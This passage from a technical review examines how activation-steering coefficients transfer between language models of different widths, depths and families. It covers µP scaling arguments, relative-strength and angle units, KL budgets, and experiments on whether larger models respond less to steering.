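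Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this formula to derive how each token's probability changes with α. The probability rises as long as the token's M is above the average M of the model's current predictions. That average also rises with α, because probability moves to tokens with a high M, and it eventually exceeds the M of most tokens. Most probabilities therefore rise to a single peak and then fall, and only those of the tokens with the highest M keep rising. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a smaller α than tokens within it, which leaves a range of strengths where the target concept dominates but the output has not yet collapsed onto a few words.

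As α increases, the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve and never falls. Near α = 0, the formula also shows that cross-entropy (prediction error) rises by α² times half the average variance of M, so steering does more damage when M varies widely among the tokens the model is likely to produce. As α approaches infinity, all the probability goes to the tokens with the highest M.

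None of these formulas contains the width. Two models of different widths that had learned the same data perfectly would have the same M for every token, and therefore the same curves, so a coefficient that worked in one would work equally well in the other. This is an inference, because the paper does not test whether α transfers between sizes. The inference agrees with the µP derivation on difference-of-means vectors, and it doesn't need the assumption about entry sizes. If the wider model has an h twice as long and a W half as large, v is also twice as long and Wv is unchanged. Rescaling v to unit length would undo this compensation.

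But perfect training is a strong assumption, and larger models usually predict text better than smaller ones. If the larger model gave "laughter" a probability of 16% after joyful contexts and still 1% elsewhere, its M would be about 2.8 instead of 2.1. Steering it would then take about three quarters of the coefficient to have the same effect on that word.

### What eleven models confirmed

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two Gemma 3 models, two smaller Qwen3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each concept, they built a difference-of-means vector from 500 passages that expressed it and 500 that did not. To measure concept probability, they sampled 32 continuations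 of each of 12 prompts at each steering strength and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

The rise and fall of individual token probabilities and the U-shaped cross-entropy curve both appeared across models and concepts. The S-shaped curve for concept probability was less reliable, and the researchers describe this prediction as "more often true than false". It held less well for difficult concepts such as lying and for steering at early layers. In some cases, punctuation dominated the output before concept words did. When Gemma 3 1B was steered toward evil, the curve had an odd shape: it rose early, dipped and rose again. The researchers traced the early rise to the judge, which had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of it.

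These experiments support the shapes of the curves at many model sizes, but transfer depends on where the curves lie along the α axis. Two models can both have an S-shaped curve and still need very different values of α to reach its steep part. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend tuning α separately for each model, by finding the largest value before the output clearly degenerates and then searching below it for the value that makes the concept most likely while keeping cross-entropy within a set limit. They also prove that the peaks occur at different strengths for different prompts, so even within one model a single α is a compromise.

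### Where the comparison with training breaks down

The learning rate and the steering coefficient α both set the size of a change, but width affects them differently. µP's 1/n rule corrects for sums that get longer as the width grows, whereas steering adds its vector directly to the residual stream. Applying that rule to α when moving from a width of 2,048 to 8,192 would cut it to a quarter. According to the derivation, α should instead stay constant for a difference-of-means vector and double for a unit-length one, so the push would be four times too weak in the first case and eight times too weak in the second.

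The learning rate and α are also tuned for different goals. The best learning rate is the one that gives the lowest loss at the end of training. The best α by that criterion would always be 0, since any push raises the loss of a well-trained model. The best α instead depends on how the engineer chooses to balance the behaviour against the quality of the text, and the engineer has to use the same balance on both models to make a valid comparison.

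Steering also acts on a trained network, so it depends on how training changed the activations, and the developers of public model families may not have used µP. Under standard parametrization, a wider network needs a lower learning rate. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) points out that if the developer divides every learning rate by the width, activations in a very wide network hardly move from their random starting values. The learned part of each activation would then shrink relative to the whole. Concept vectors might shrink with it, in which case α would have to rise even for difference-of-means vectors. Developers avoid this extreme by tuning their learning rates, but without µP the constant entry sizes in the derivation are not guaranteed.

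Wu and colleagues are pessimistic about raw coefficients for this reason. They point out that with an unscaled vector, the size of the push depends unpredictably on both the vector's length and the model. For example, Bao and colleagues use very different coefficients for different models in one of the methods they compare. The vectors start with a length of about 1, and training draws coefficients at random from a fixed set meant to make the push about as long as a typical activation at the steered layer. The set runs from 2 to 20 for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and from 20 to 200 for Qwen2.5 32B, a tenfold increase. Given the models' widths of 2,304, 3,584 and 5,120, the √n rule predicts an increase of only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

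This suggests that width may be a minor influence on the coefficient when the target comes from another family, though it isn't a fair test of the derivation because Gemma and Qwen differ in much more than width. Getting the scale wrong also lowered the steering score, which ranges from 0 to 2. When Bao and colleagues tried a set from 60 to 600 on Qwen2.5 32B, the score was about 0.41. With the set from 20 to 200, their final result was 0.80.

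The later layers are another complication. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the logits of a real transformer steered at some layer as

logits = W × N(h + αv + R(α))

where R(α) is the sum of everything that later blocks add to the stream. The simplified model leaves out both N and R. Since later blocks read the steered stream, they may amplify the push or partly cancel it, and their response need not be proportional to α. The experiments show the effect of this. When the researchers steered at intermediate layers, the tokens that dominated at large α were generally not those with the most extreme log-odds. At the final layer they were, and there no later blocks can respond.

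Normalization keeps R bounded however large α becomes, so R is negligible when steering is very strong. It still matters at strengths that leave the text readable. The convergence argument covers R when only the width changes, but most model families also get deeper as they grow. A larger model then has more blocks between the steered layer and the output, and neither µP's width rule nor the simplified model gives a way to predict their effect.

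### Steering as a small weight update

Steering also has a more direct link to training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is the same as changing the layer's bias, the constant the layer adds to its output whatever the input. Under µP with Adam, biases keep the same learning rate at every width, so each entry moves as far in a wide network as in a narrow one. A steering vector that followed this rule would have entries of the same size at every width and a length that grows as √n, which is what the derivation assumes for difference-of-means vectors.

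*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes how changing a weight matrix differs from adding a steering vector. If training changes a matrix by ΔW, the output for an input z changes by ΔW × z, which varies across tokens and prompts. A steering vector instead shifts every token by the same amount.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely steering can imitate a weight update. The analysis covers the gated feed-forward block that most current language models use, which has two input matrices and one output matrix. A small change Δh in the activation h changes the output of an input matrix W by W × Δh, while a small change ΔW in the matrix changes that output by ΔW × h. Both changes then pass through the rest of the block in the same way. Fine-tuning also changes the output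 matrix, which adds a term that steering after the block can reproduce but steering before it cannot.

The feed-forward block contributes only part of what a layer passes on. In the Llama model that Adila and colleagues examined, the block's output was 40 to 70% as large as the layer's full output. They therefore intervene after the block's output has joined the residual stream, where the intervention also affects what attention and earlier layers contributed. Trained interventions at this point came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, with 0.04% as many trained parameters.

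The equivalence holds for small changes, but steering often needs large ones. The interventions in these experiments also compute their shift from the current activation, so they can do more than a fixed vector can. Even this kind of steering is not interchangeable with fine-tuning, because steering after the block changes both the incoming stream and the block's output, while fine-tuning the block changes only the output.

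### Trained interventions have learning rates of their own

The link to weight updates matters most for trained interventions, because these have learning rates and µP's reasoning applies to learning rates. Bao and colleagues work out the rules for a steering vector whose direction v and coefficient α are trained together with Adam. They require the entries of αv to keep a constant size as the width grows, and the changes in v and in α each to contribute a constant amount at every step, so that neither accounts for all the learning.

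This leaves some freedom in how to divide the scaling between α and v. They choose to start v with entries of about 1/√n, so that its length doesn't depend on the width n, and to start α at β√n, where β is a constant that the engineer tunes. The learning rate of v is then proportional to 1/√n and that of α to √n. When the width increases from 2,048 to 8,192, the starting value of α and its learning rate double, and the learning rate of v halves. If the engineer trained the product αv as a single vector, its learning rate would be the same at every width, in line with µP's rule for biases.

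The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. In earlier work, training with the coefficient α fixed at 1 had almost no effect, with scores of 0.07 and 0.02 on the two Gemma models. Training the direction and coefficient together raised the scores to 0.74 and 0.82. On Qwen2.5 32B, joint training scored 0.92, compared with 0.80 when a search set the coefficient after training.

The researchers tuned β separately for each model and tried only 1, 2, 4 and 8. The best value was between 1 and 4 in every case, which is consistent with transfer but doesn't establish it, because they did not measure what would have happened if they had kept the small model's value. Their learning rates also did not follow the width rule closely. They tried only two values for the direction's learning rate, 0.04 and 0.08, and used 0.04 in most of the final runs on all three models.

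A successful transfer here would save a lot of computation. Once the training settings are right for a layer of a given model, new vectors for that layer need no search over α. By the researchers' count, finding those settings can take up to 768 more runs than the older method, and the new method saves computation overall only after about 55 vectors. If β and the learning rates carried over from a small model by rule, an engineer could avoid most of that search on the large one.

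### An experiment that would settle the width question

No one seems to have published an experiment that tunes steering on a family of models trained under µP. It would not have to be expensive. Someone could train language models with widths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, all with the same depth, data and number of training steps, and with independent weight decay so that the learning rate transfers well. Small models should be good enough for simple concepts such as joy, since the curves that Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicted appeared even in the smallest GPT-2.

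The experimenter would build a difference-of-means vector at the same layer of each model, measure its length and that of the residual stream, and sweep α in small steps. The derivation predicts that both lengths grow as √n and that the best α stays the same. If the vector is instead scaled to unit length, the best α should be 2.8 times larger at a width of 4,096 than at 512. The experimenter would use transfer loss to judge whether any departure from these predictions matters in practice.

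The measured lengths would help explain a failure. If v grew more slowly than the residual stream, the assumption about entry sizes would be wrong, and an engineer could correct for it by measuring both lengths on the target model. If both grew as predicted but the best α still changed, the cause would more likely be how the later layers respond, which is harder to correct for. Testing a second model family with standard parametrization would show whether µP makes a difference.

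The two Pythia pairs that differ almost only in width allow a first test that needs less compute, though it would not test µP itself. For unit-length vectors, the √n rule predicts that the best coefficient rises by a factor of 1.41 from the 410M model to the 1.4B, and by 1.26 from the 2.8B to the 6.9B. A sweep that doubles α at each step would be too coarse to detect either increase.

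## In what units does a steering strength mean the same thing in two models?

Published steering strengths vary widely, even between models of similar size. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used unit-length vectors to reduce sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3 32B, steering about halfway through each model. It tested coefficients of 500 to 5,000 on Gemma, in both directions, and 50 to 500 on Qwen. Qwen's range was ten times lower because its activations are shorter at the steered layer. Since Qwen is the larger model, a rule that raised the coefficient with model size would have changed it in the wrong direction.

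Steering strengths can differ almost as much between models with nearly the same number of parameters. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) lists the strengths that an earlier paper reported for its method, ODESteer, which adapts the push to each activation. These strengths ran from 20 to 23 for Falcon-7B and from 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B. Without a common unit, an engineer can't compare such numbers or carry them from one model to another.

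### What the raw coefficient leaves out

The length of the push is α times the length of the steering vector. If the vector has a length of 1, α is the length of the push. If the vector is a difference of means, α measures the push in multiples of the average gap between examples with the behaviour and examples without it. An α of 2 is then a substantial push, but with a unit-length vector it may have no effect.

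The more meaningful unit is the gap between the average activations with and without the behaviour. In any model, steering with α = 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average with it. This unit corrects for a model in which all vectors are longer, but not for one in which the concept takes up a smaller share of the residual stream. To correct for that, the engineer also needs to know the typical norm of the residual stream's activations.

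### Why residual streams differ in length

The residual stream is a running sum, and its length generally grows as layers add to it. If every layer adds a vector of the same length, at right angles to the current sum, the stream's length grows roughly as the square root of the number of layers. It is then about twice as long after layer 16 as after layer 4, so a steering vector of fixed length has about half the relative strength at layer 16. The stream grows faster if the layers' outputs tend to point the same way.

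This also matters when the target model is deeper than the source. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 32 of 64 are both halfway through, but layer 32 has twice as many blocks before it. In this simple picture, its residual stream vector is 1.4 times as long, even if the models have the same width.

Architecture affects how much activation length varies within a layer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* covers seven models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 70B. In the Llama and Qwen models, activations at the middle and later layers had fairly similar lengths from one prompt to the next. In Gemma 2 9B, the lengths varied much more at most layers, which the researchers attribute mainly to Gemma's normalization after each block. Dalili and colleagues measured this variation at the last token of question-and-answer pairs. Beyond the first three layers, the standard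 deviation was at most 8.5% of the mean in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but reached 12.8% in Gemma 2 2B.

### Relative strength

Raj defines relative strength as

η = |α| × m / r

where m is the length of the steering vector and r is now the average length of the unsteered residual stream at the same layer. To carry a setting over, the engineer keeps η the same and solves for α on the target model:

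α on target = η × (r on target) / (m on target)

The table shows a conversion with invented lengths.

| | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the steering vector, m | 20 | 30 |
| Average length of the residual stream, r | 100 | 250 |
| Relative strength, η | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| α for the difference-of-means vector | 1 | 1.67 |
| α for the same vector at unit length | 20 | 50 |

Without the conversion, α = 1 would give the target a relative strength of only 0.12, and a unit-length coefficient of 20 would give it 0.08. If m and r had grown by the same factor, as the µP derivation predicts when only the width changes, α = 1 would have carried over unchanged.

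Both lengths are easy to measure, since the engineer needs the target's own steering vector anyway and can record r on a few ordinary prompts. But r depends on which tokens are averaged. According to *A Geometric Account*, the first token of a prompt in Llama and Qwen models has lengths unlike those of the other tokens and can distort an average over short texts. The conversion would be wrong if the engineer included that token for one model and not the other.

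Papers also apply relative strength in different ways. Raj adds a push of the same length at every token and describes its strength relative to the average r. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* instead scales the push to each token's own activation, because a fixed coefficient would not transfer between its three models. Suppose r is 100 and two tokens have activation lengths of 50 and 150. A fixed push of 20 is 0.2 of r, but its relative strength is 0.4 at the first token and 0.13 at the second. Scaling to each token gives pushes of 10 and 30, so the relative strength is 0.2 at both. The difference matters most in models such as Gemma, where activation lengths vary a lot.

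### Do tuned settings agree once they are in this unit?

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* lets us compare tuned steering strengths across three models from different families. The researchers tuned the strength in steps of 0.1, using both difference-of-means vectors and vectors from their own method, which filters out variation that a concept shares with other concepts. One task was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common misconceptions. They tuned separately on each half of the questions. Another task was to work each of 50 concepts, such as fishing or dog training, into answers to unrelated requests. For the concepts, the table gives the median of the best strengths the paper lists.

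| Best relative strength | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, difference of means | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| TruthfulQA, filtered vectors | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.8 |
| 50 concepts, difference of means (median) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 50 concepts, filtered vectors (median) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

On any one set of questions or concepts, the models' best strengths differ by less than a factor of two. Some of the spread is noise, since Gemma's best strength with filtered vectors on TruthfulQA is twice as large on one half of the questions as on the other.

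The best strength for an individual concept often differed between the two models. With filtered vectors, it ranged from 0 to 0.9 in Llama and from 0.2 to 1 in Qwen. The two models' best strengths were within 0.1 of each other for 27 of the 50 concepts, which is only modest agreement given that so many values cluster around 0.6. For dog training, the best strength was 0.6 in Llama and 1 in Qwen. The best strengths for difference-of-means vectors scattered even more, but many of those vectors hardly steered the models at all, so their best strengths are close to arbitrary.

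These records don't include the transfer loss, which could be small even for dog training if Qwen's score changes little between 0.6 and 1.

In Raj's experiments, the increase in prediction error on Wikipedia text closely followed relative strength (η) across 56 tuned settings on four models, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical rankings). Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.56 in Llama 2 to 0.91 in Llama 3.1. So η is a fairly good guide to how much steering damages the text.

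Relative strength is a worse guide to behaviour. In a separate experiment, Raj steered one behaviour at η = 0.20 and measured how much another behaviour changed, at seven depths in each model. The average change was about 0.036 on a probability scale at 42% of the model's depth, at least twice the change at any other depth (0.006 to 0.016). These are side effects, which may vary with depth differently from the intended effect.

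### Angles instead of lengths

The engineer could also measure strength as the angle through which steering turns an activation. If the steering vector is at right angles to the activation, a relative strength of η turns the activation by arctan(η), which is 11 degrees at η = 0.2. It also lengthens the activation, by 2% at η = 0.2 and by 41% at η = 1.

Activations that already point partly along the steering vector turn less. If c is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the vector before steering, then afterwards it is

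new c = (c + η) / √(1 + η² + 2ηc)

An activation that starts at 60 degrees to the steering vector has a cosine of c = 0.5. Steering at a relative strength of η = 0.2 raises c to 0.63, or 51 degrees, so the activation turns by only 9 degrees. The same relative strength therefore turns activations by different amounts across tokens, and the range of turns can differ between models.

Spherical steering removes this variation by rotating each activation until its cosine with the steering vector reaches a target value, while keeping the activation's length unchanged. The unit of strength is the target cosine, which contains neither m nor r. *A Geometric Account* tests whether this discards anything important by training simple classifiers to recognize truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only an activation's direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, and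 those given only its length did little better than chance.

However, length affected the quality of the text. With a target cosine of 0.7, making the rotated activations 20% longer improved perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the steering effect by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Ordinary addition also lengthens activations, and it did less damage than spherical steering when the researchers chose its strength separately for each token to reach the same cosine. But when they gave every token the same push, shrinking the activations back to their original length made little difference. The researchers conclude that steering needs two numbers, one for angle and one for length. Their main comparisons average over the seven models, so they don't establish that the same pair of numbers works for both a 1B and a 70B model.

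Dalili and colleagues use a related unit. Their method rotates an activation by a fraction of the angle between it and the desired direction, and rotates it less if it is already well aligned. The table compares the best fractions on TruthfulQA with the strengths reported for ODESteer.

| Model | ODESteer strength | Best fraction of the angle |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3–4 | about 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4–6 | about 0.6 |
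| Qwen2.5-7B | 13–16 | about 0.4 |

The spread shrinks from roughly a factor of four to less than two. The order also reverses, with Qwen's strength the highest in the middle column and the lowest in the last. The two columns come from different methods, so the unit may not be the only reason. The best fraction also depended on the task. On a test of helpfulness, Mistral and Qwen got worse as the fraction rose.

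A steering setting stated in degrees can still be unstable. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* includes a method that rotates activations within a fixed plane. On TruthfulQA, the method's best rotation for Llama was 300 degrees on one half of the questions and 50 degrees on the other. For Qwen it was 70 and 60 degrees, and for Gemma it was zero on both.

### Budgets on the change in output

All of these units describe the push itself. An engineer can instead set a limit on what the push does to the model's output and look for the coefficient that reaches it. One measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-word probabilities p before steering and q after it:

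KL = sum over words of p × ln(p / q)

If a model gives two words a probability of 50% each and steering changes this to 55% and 45%, the KL divergence is about 0.005. A change to 60% and 40% gives about 0.020, so doubling a small shift quadruples the divergence.

To carry a setting over, the engineer would measure the average KL divergence that the tuned coefficient causes on the source model, then adjust α on the target until the divergence matches. This takes a few passes over a fixed set of prompts and doesn't require generating or judging answers. It also accounts for how the later layers respond, which neither relative strength nor angle can do.

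However, KL divergence counts every change in the output, wanted or not. Raj compared steering vectors with random directions adjusted to cause about the same KL divergence on 48 prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. The steering vectors raised the average probability of the intended answer by between 0.08 and 0.17, depending on the model. The random directions raised it by 0.014 in Llama 2 and by 0.001 or less in the other three models. Two vectors can therefore cause similar KL divergence but have very different effects on the target behaviour. If the target model's vector matches the behaviour less well, the same KL divergence will produce a weaker effect.

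An accuracy budget, such as the one Raj set on three benchmarks, limits something engineers care about more directly, but the same budget can protect different abilities in different models. In Raj's experiments, MMLU most often set the limit for Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, frequently set it for the other models.

Small accuracy losses are also hard to measure. With a budget of 1 point, only 9 of 24 settings kept their effect and stayed within budget on fresh questions, compared with 40 of 55 at 3 points. Raj notes that the strict test may have failed some settings that did no real harm. Measuring such losses on a large model takes thousands of benchmark questions per coefficient, so an accuracy budget works better as a final check than as a way to convert settings.

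### Steering the log-probabilities directly

Some methods change the model's output scores instead of its residual stream. For example, an engineer can compute the log-probability of each word with and without an instruction to be cheerful, and add a multiple of the difference to the word's original score. Adding 2 to a word's score multiplies its odds by about 7.4 in any model, whatever the model's width or the length of its activations.

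A unit that doesn't depend on width solves the conversion problem, but the best setting can still differ between models. If one model gives a cheerful word a probability of 1%, adding 2 to its score raises this to about 7%. If another gives it 10%, the same addition raises it to about 45%. The instruction may also shift the scores more in one model than in the other, and the same multiple then has a larger effect in that model.

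### The examples behind the vector

The number of examples used to build a steering vector also affects its best coefficient. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, varied this number for vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and tried coefficients from 1 to 10. With few examples, the target trait peaked at a low coefficient. With more examples, the trait kept getting stronger at higher coefficients, and it took a larger coefficient to make text quality collapse. The vectors also got shorter as the number of examples increased.

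Averaging can explain both results. A difference of means contains the real difference between the two kinds of example, with some length s, plus noise from the particular examples chosen. If σ is the typical size of the noise in a single pair, then with N pairs

m² ≈ s² + σ²/N

Suppose, using invented figures, that s = 10 and σ = 50. The vector then has a length of about 18.7 with 10 pairs and about 10.5 with 250 pairs. The noise disturbs the text without strengthening the trait, so the vector from 10 pairs would do too much damage at a coefficient below the one that suits the vector from 250 pairs.

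Relative strength does not correct for this. If r is 100, a relative strength of 0.2 means a push of length 20. With the vector from 10 pairs, about 10.7 of that lies along the real difference, compared with 19.1 for the vector from 250 pairs. An engineer who used 250 pairs on the small model but only 10 on the large one, to save compute, would steer the large model little more than half as hard toward the behaviour at the same η. Using the same examples for both models is safer, though it doesn't guarantee equally clean vectors if one model's activations are noisier. Bas and Novak tested only one model and plot results for only one persona, a vegan, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

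### How much is left to tune

Normalization removes differences in the length of activations and steering vectors, which probably account for most of the tenfold gaps between model families. After normalization, the average best strengths for whole sets of concepts differ by a factor of 1.5 or less, and most of the remaining variation comes from the concept, the layer and the quality of the vector. This makes the search on the target model much shorter. Three or four values would cover a factor of two on either side of a converted setting, whereas doubling from 50 to 5,000 takes eight.

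Models also seem to differ in how sensitive they are to steering. Kelkar and colleagues settled on a coefficient of 2,000 for their main vectors in Gemma and 200 in Qwen, so the tenfold conversion held to within the coarse steps of their search. They then tried random unit vectors at the same coefficients. These lowered the sycophancy score (a difference in log-probability between the sycophantic and the honest answer) by an average of 0.15 in Gemma and 0.76 in Qwen, though the effect varied widely between random vectors. Tenfold may not have been the exact ratio of the two models' activation lengths, but Qwen may also be more sensitive to any added vector. If so, the same relative strength would be riskier in Qwen, and measuring activation lengths would not reveal the added risk.

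Hardly any of this evidence concerns model size. The tuned strengths come mostly from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in different families, and Kelkar and colleagues' two models are also close in size. A unit can bring the tuned strengths for Llama, Qwen and Gemma within a factor of two of one another at 8 billion parameters, but the strength needed in that unit could still rise steadily from 1 billion to 70 billion if larger models respond less to a push of the same relative strength.

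## Do larger models respond less to steering?

A larger model may need a higher relative strength to show the same behaviour, so a strength tuned on a small model would be too weak. Or its response may peak at the same relative strength but be weaker, in which case the tuned strength is still right. The range between too weak and too strong may also be narrower, so that an error that is harmless in the small model would spoil the large model's output.

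Most experiments that compare model sizes don't separate these possibilities, and their results conflict. Steering got weaker with size in Llama 2 but stronger in some tests on Qwen3 and Pythia.

### A decline in Llama 2

Ali and colleagues added or subtracted a refusal vector at one layer at a time in the chat versions of Llama 2, and measured how much this changed the probability of the matching answer to a multiple-choice question. They took the largest change across layers as the model's peak effectiveness y, and fitted a curve to the number of parameters x, in billions:

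y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

The curve falls from 0.208 at 7 billion parameters to 0.091 at 13 billion and 0.081 at 70 billion. More than nine tenths of this decline occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the roughly fivefold increase from 13 to 70 billion lowers the value by only 0.010.

A curve with three adjustable numbers can usually pass exactly through three points, so a good fit is no evidence that this curve has the right shape. Testing the shape would take a fourth model. The curve also can't be used for the small models an engineer would want to tune on, because below about 2.3 billion parameters it predicts a change in probability of more than 1, which is impossible.

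Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because they do more computation after the steered layer. If so, a larger model would need stronger steering. But the vector's length relative to the residual stream is unknown in each model. In the Qwen3 models that Wu and colleagues measured, this relative length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, a factor of about 2.3. The Llama 2 effect fell by about the same factor between 7B and 13B. If the effect is roughly proportional to relative length, a difference that large could explain the whole drop even if both models are equally sensitive to steering. Ali and colleagues list a larger multiplier among the first experiments to try next.

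The effect of steering also depends on how the model behaves without it. At all three sizes, steering away from refusal worked much better than steering toward it. Ali and colleagues think this is because chat training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal. Adding 1 to the log-odds of an answer raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 95% only to 98%. So a larger model that starts closer to one extreme can look less steerable than a smaller one, even when steering shifts the log-odds of both equally.

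This experiment gives an engineer who tuned a steering strength on the 7B model good reason to include higher strengths in the search on the 70B model, but it doesn't show how much higher to go.

### A rise in Qwen3 that came from the measurements

Wu and colleagues steered 17 models toward concepts. The models came from five families and ranged from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, but the main comparison uses five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B. They first followed the common practice of adding the unscaled difference-of-means vector with a fixed coefficient at a fixed layer and recording the probability of the concept's first token. The effect grew with each increase in model size, so larger models appeared easier to steer.

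However, the same coefficient steered some models more than twice as strongly as others in relative terms. The ratio ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, with no clear dependence on model size. In another case where the larger model needed the lower coefficient, *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) used about 26 on a 3B model and about 20 on an 8B model. Using 26 on the larger model would have steered it about 30% more strongly than intended.

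Wu and colleagues then switched to relative strength and used a stricter test. A concept such as Paris passes if its vector makes words about Paris more likely relative to words about a control concept such as Tokyo, if the Tokyo vector does the reverse, and if random vectors do neither. When they steered every model two thirds of the way through its layers at a relative strength of 1, the pass rates were erratic. For the second set of pass rates in the table, they tried 15 combinations of layer and strength on some of the concepts and scored the best one on the rest. The last column gives the average shift in log-probability toward the target concept and away from the control at those chosen settings.

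| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, same settings for all | Pass rate, settings chosen for each model | Average effect, settings chosen for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The first set of pass rates comes from only eight concepts and the second from 24, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The first set still shows the risk of using one relative strength and one relative depth for a whole model family. Wu and colleagues blame the layer more than the strength, since two thirds of the way up was too shallow for every model. Settings tuned on the smallest model might have transferred better than this hand-picked pair, but Wu and colleagues didn't report that test.

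### No detected trend is not a constant

With settings chosen for each model, Wu and colleagues detected no trend in the average effect as model size increased. The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.11 to +0.73, includes both zero and slopes more than twice as steep as their estimate. They describe the test as underpowered and estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

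The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the interval comes from resampling the 24 concepts and so accounts for variation between concepts but not between models. The effect varies a lot between models. The 1.7B effect is two and a half times the 4B effect, which no smooth trend with size could produce. Fitting a straight line to the five model averages gives almost the same slope but an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3.

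Going from 8B to 70B parameters is about 3.1 doublings in size. Extended that far, the published interval allows the effect to change by between −0.3 and +2.3, which is small next to an effect of 13. With the wider interval, the effect could double or nearly disappear, and five separately trained models are too few to narrow that range much.

Wu and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the original method had produced the apparent rise. They kept the stricter measure of the effect and all 24 concepts, but varied whether they normalized the strength and whether they fixed the settings or chose them for each model. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 (interval −0.02 to +0.62) with raw strength and fixed settings, and +0.31 (interval −2.87 to +4.05) with normalized strength and chosen settings. The second interval is much wider than the one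 in the main analysis, partly because this experiment used three prompts per concept instead of six.

They conclude that the rise came from combining raw units, first-token probability and fixed settings, and that correcting any one of them removes it. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because although the correction removed the statistical significance, the estimated slope did not shrink, and the first interval only just includes zero. The experiment does show that the original rise is not good evidence of emergence.

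Wu and colleagues chose the best settings for each model, so their slope shows how the peak response changes with model size, not how the strength needed to reach it changes. They note that the best strength differed between models but don't describe any pattern by size. An engineer can reasonably expect steering to keep working on larger Qwen3 models after retuning, but the flat trend doesn't justify reusing the small model's strength.

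### Above 14 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues tried only two layers and three steering strengths on five models with 24 billion parameters or more. Steering had a clearly positive effect in all five, but in most model families the effect was weaker than in the smaller models.

| Family | Average effect, finer search | Average effect, coarser search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 11.0; 3B: 13.1; 8B: 11.0 | 70B: 4.5 |
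| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B: 6.9 to 17.2 | 32B: 4.9 |
| Mistral | 8B: 7.0 | 24B: 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 21.0 | 27B: 22.9 |

The drops in Llama and Qwen3 could come from the coarser search used for the larger models, which was more likely to miss the best steering strength. It left out relative strengths of 0.25 and 4, so a large model that steers best at a low strength would look less steerable than it is. Wu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about the trend from these models, although the drops are consistent with Ali and colleagues' claim. They did rule out the reduced numerical precision at which they ran the large models as an explanation. Qwen3 32B scored 4.9 in its 8-bit version and 4.3 in its 16-bit version, a difference within the margin of error.

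A fairer comparison would need few new runs. The two searches share one layer, about 80% of the way up the model, and three strengths at that layer. Rescoring the small models on only those three combinations would show how much of the drop comes from the difference between the searches. This is worth checking because a real drop of more than half would matter to anyone planning to steer a 70B model.

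The differences between model families are larger than any trend with size. Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen3 4B have about the same number of parameters, but the effect was 29.4 in one and 6.9 in the other. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Results varied widely, and many models showed no improvement or got worse. The usable range of strengths also differed among the four models of similar size Raj tested. If the source and target come from different families, the other differences between them will probably outweigh any correction for size.

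### Steering that starts to work as models grow

The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison across model sizes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* covers five of these models and 23 concepts, each with two possible answers, such as metal or wood.

| Pythia model | Concepts counted as steerable, out of 23 | Average rise in the target word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 | 0.011 |
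| 410M | 6 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 7 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 9 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 9 | 0.037 |

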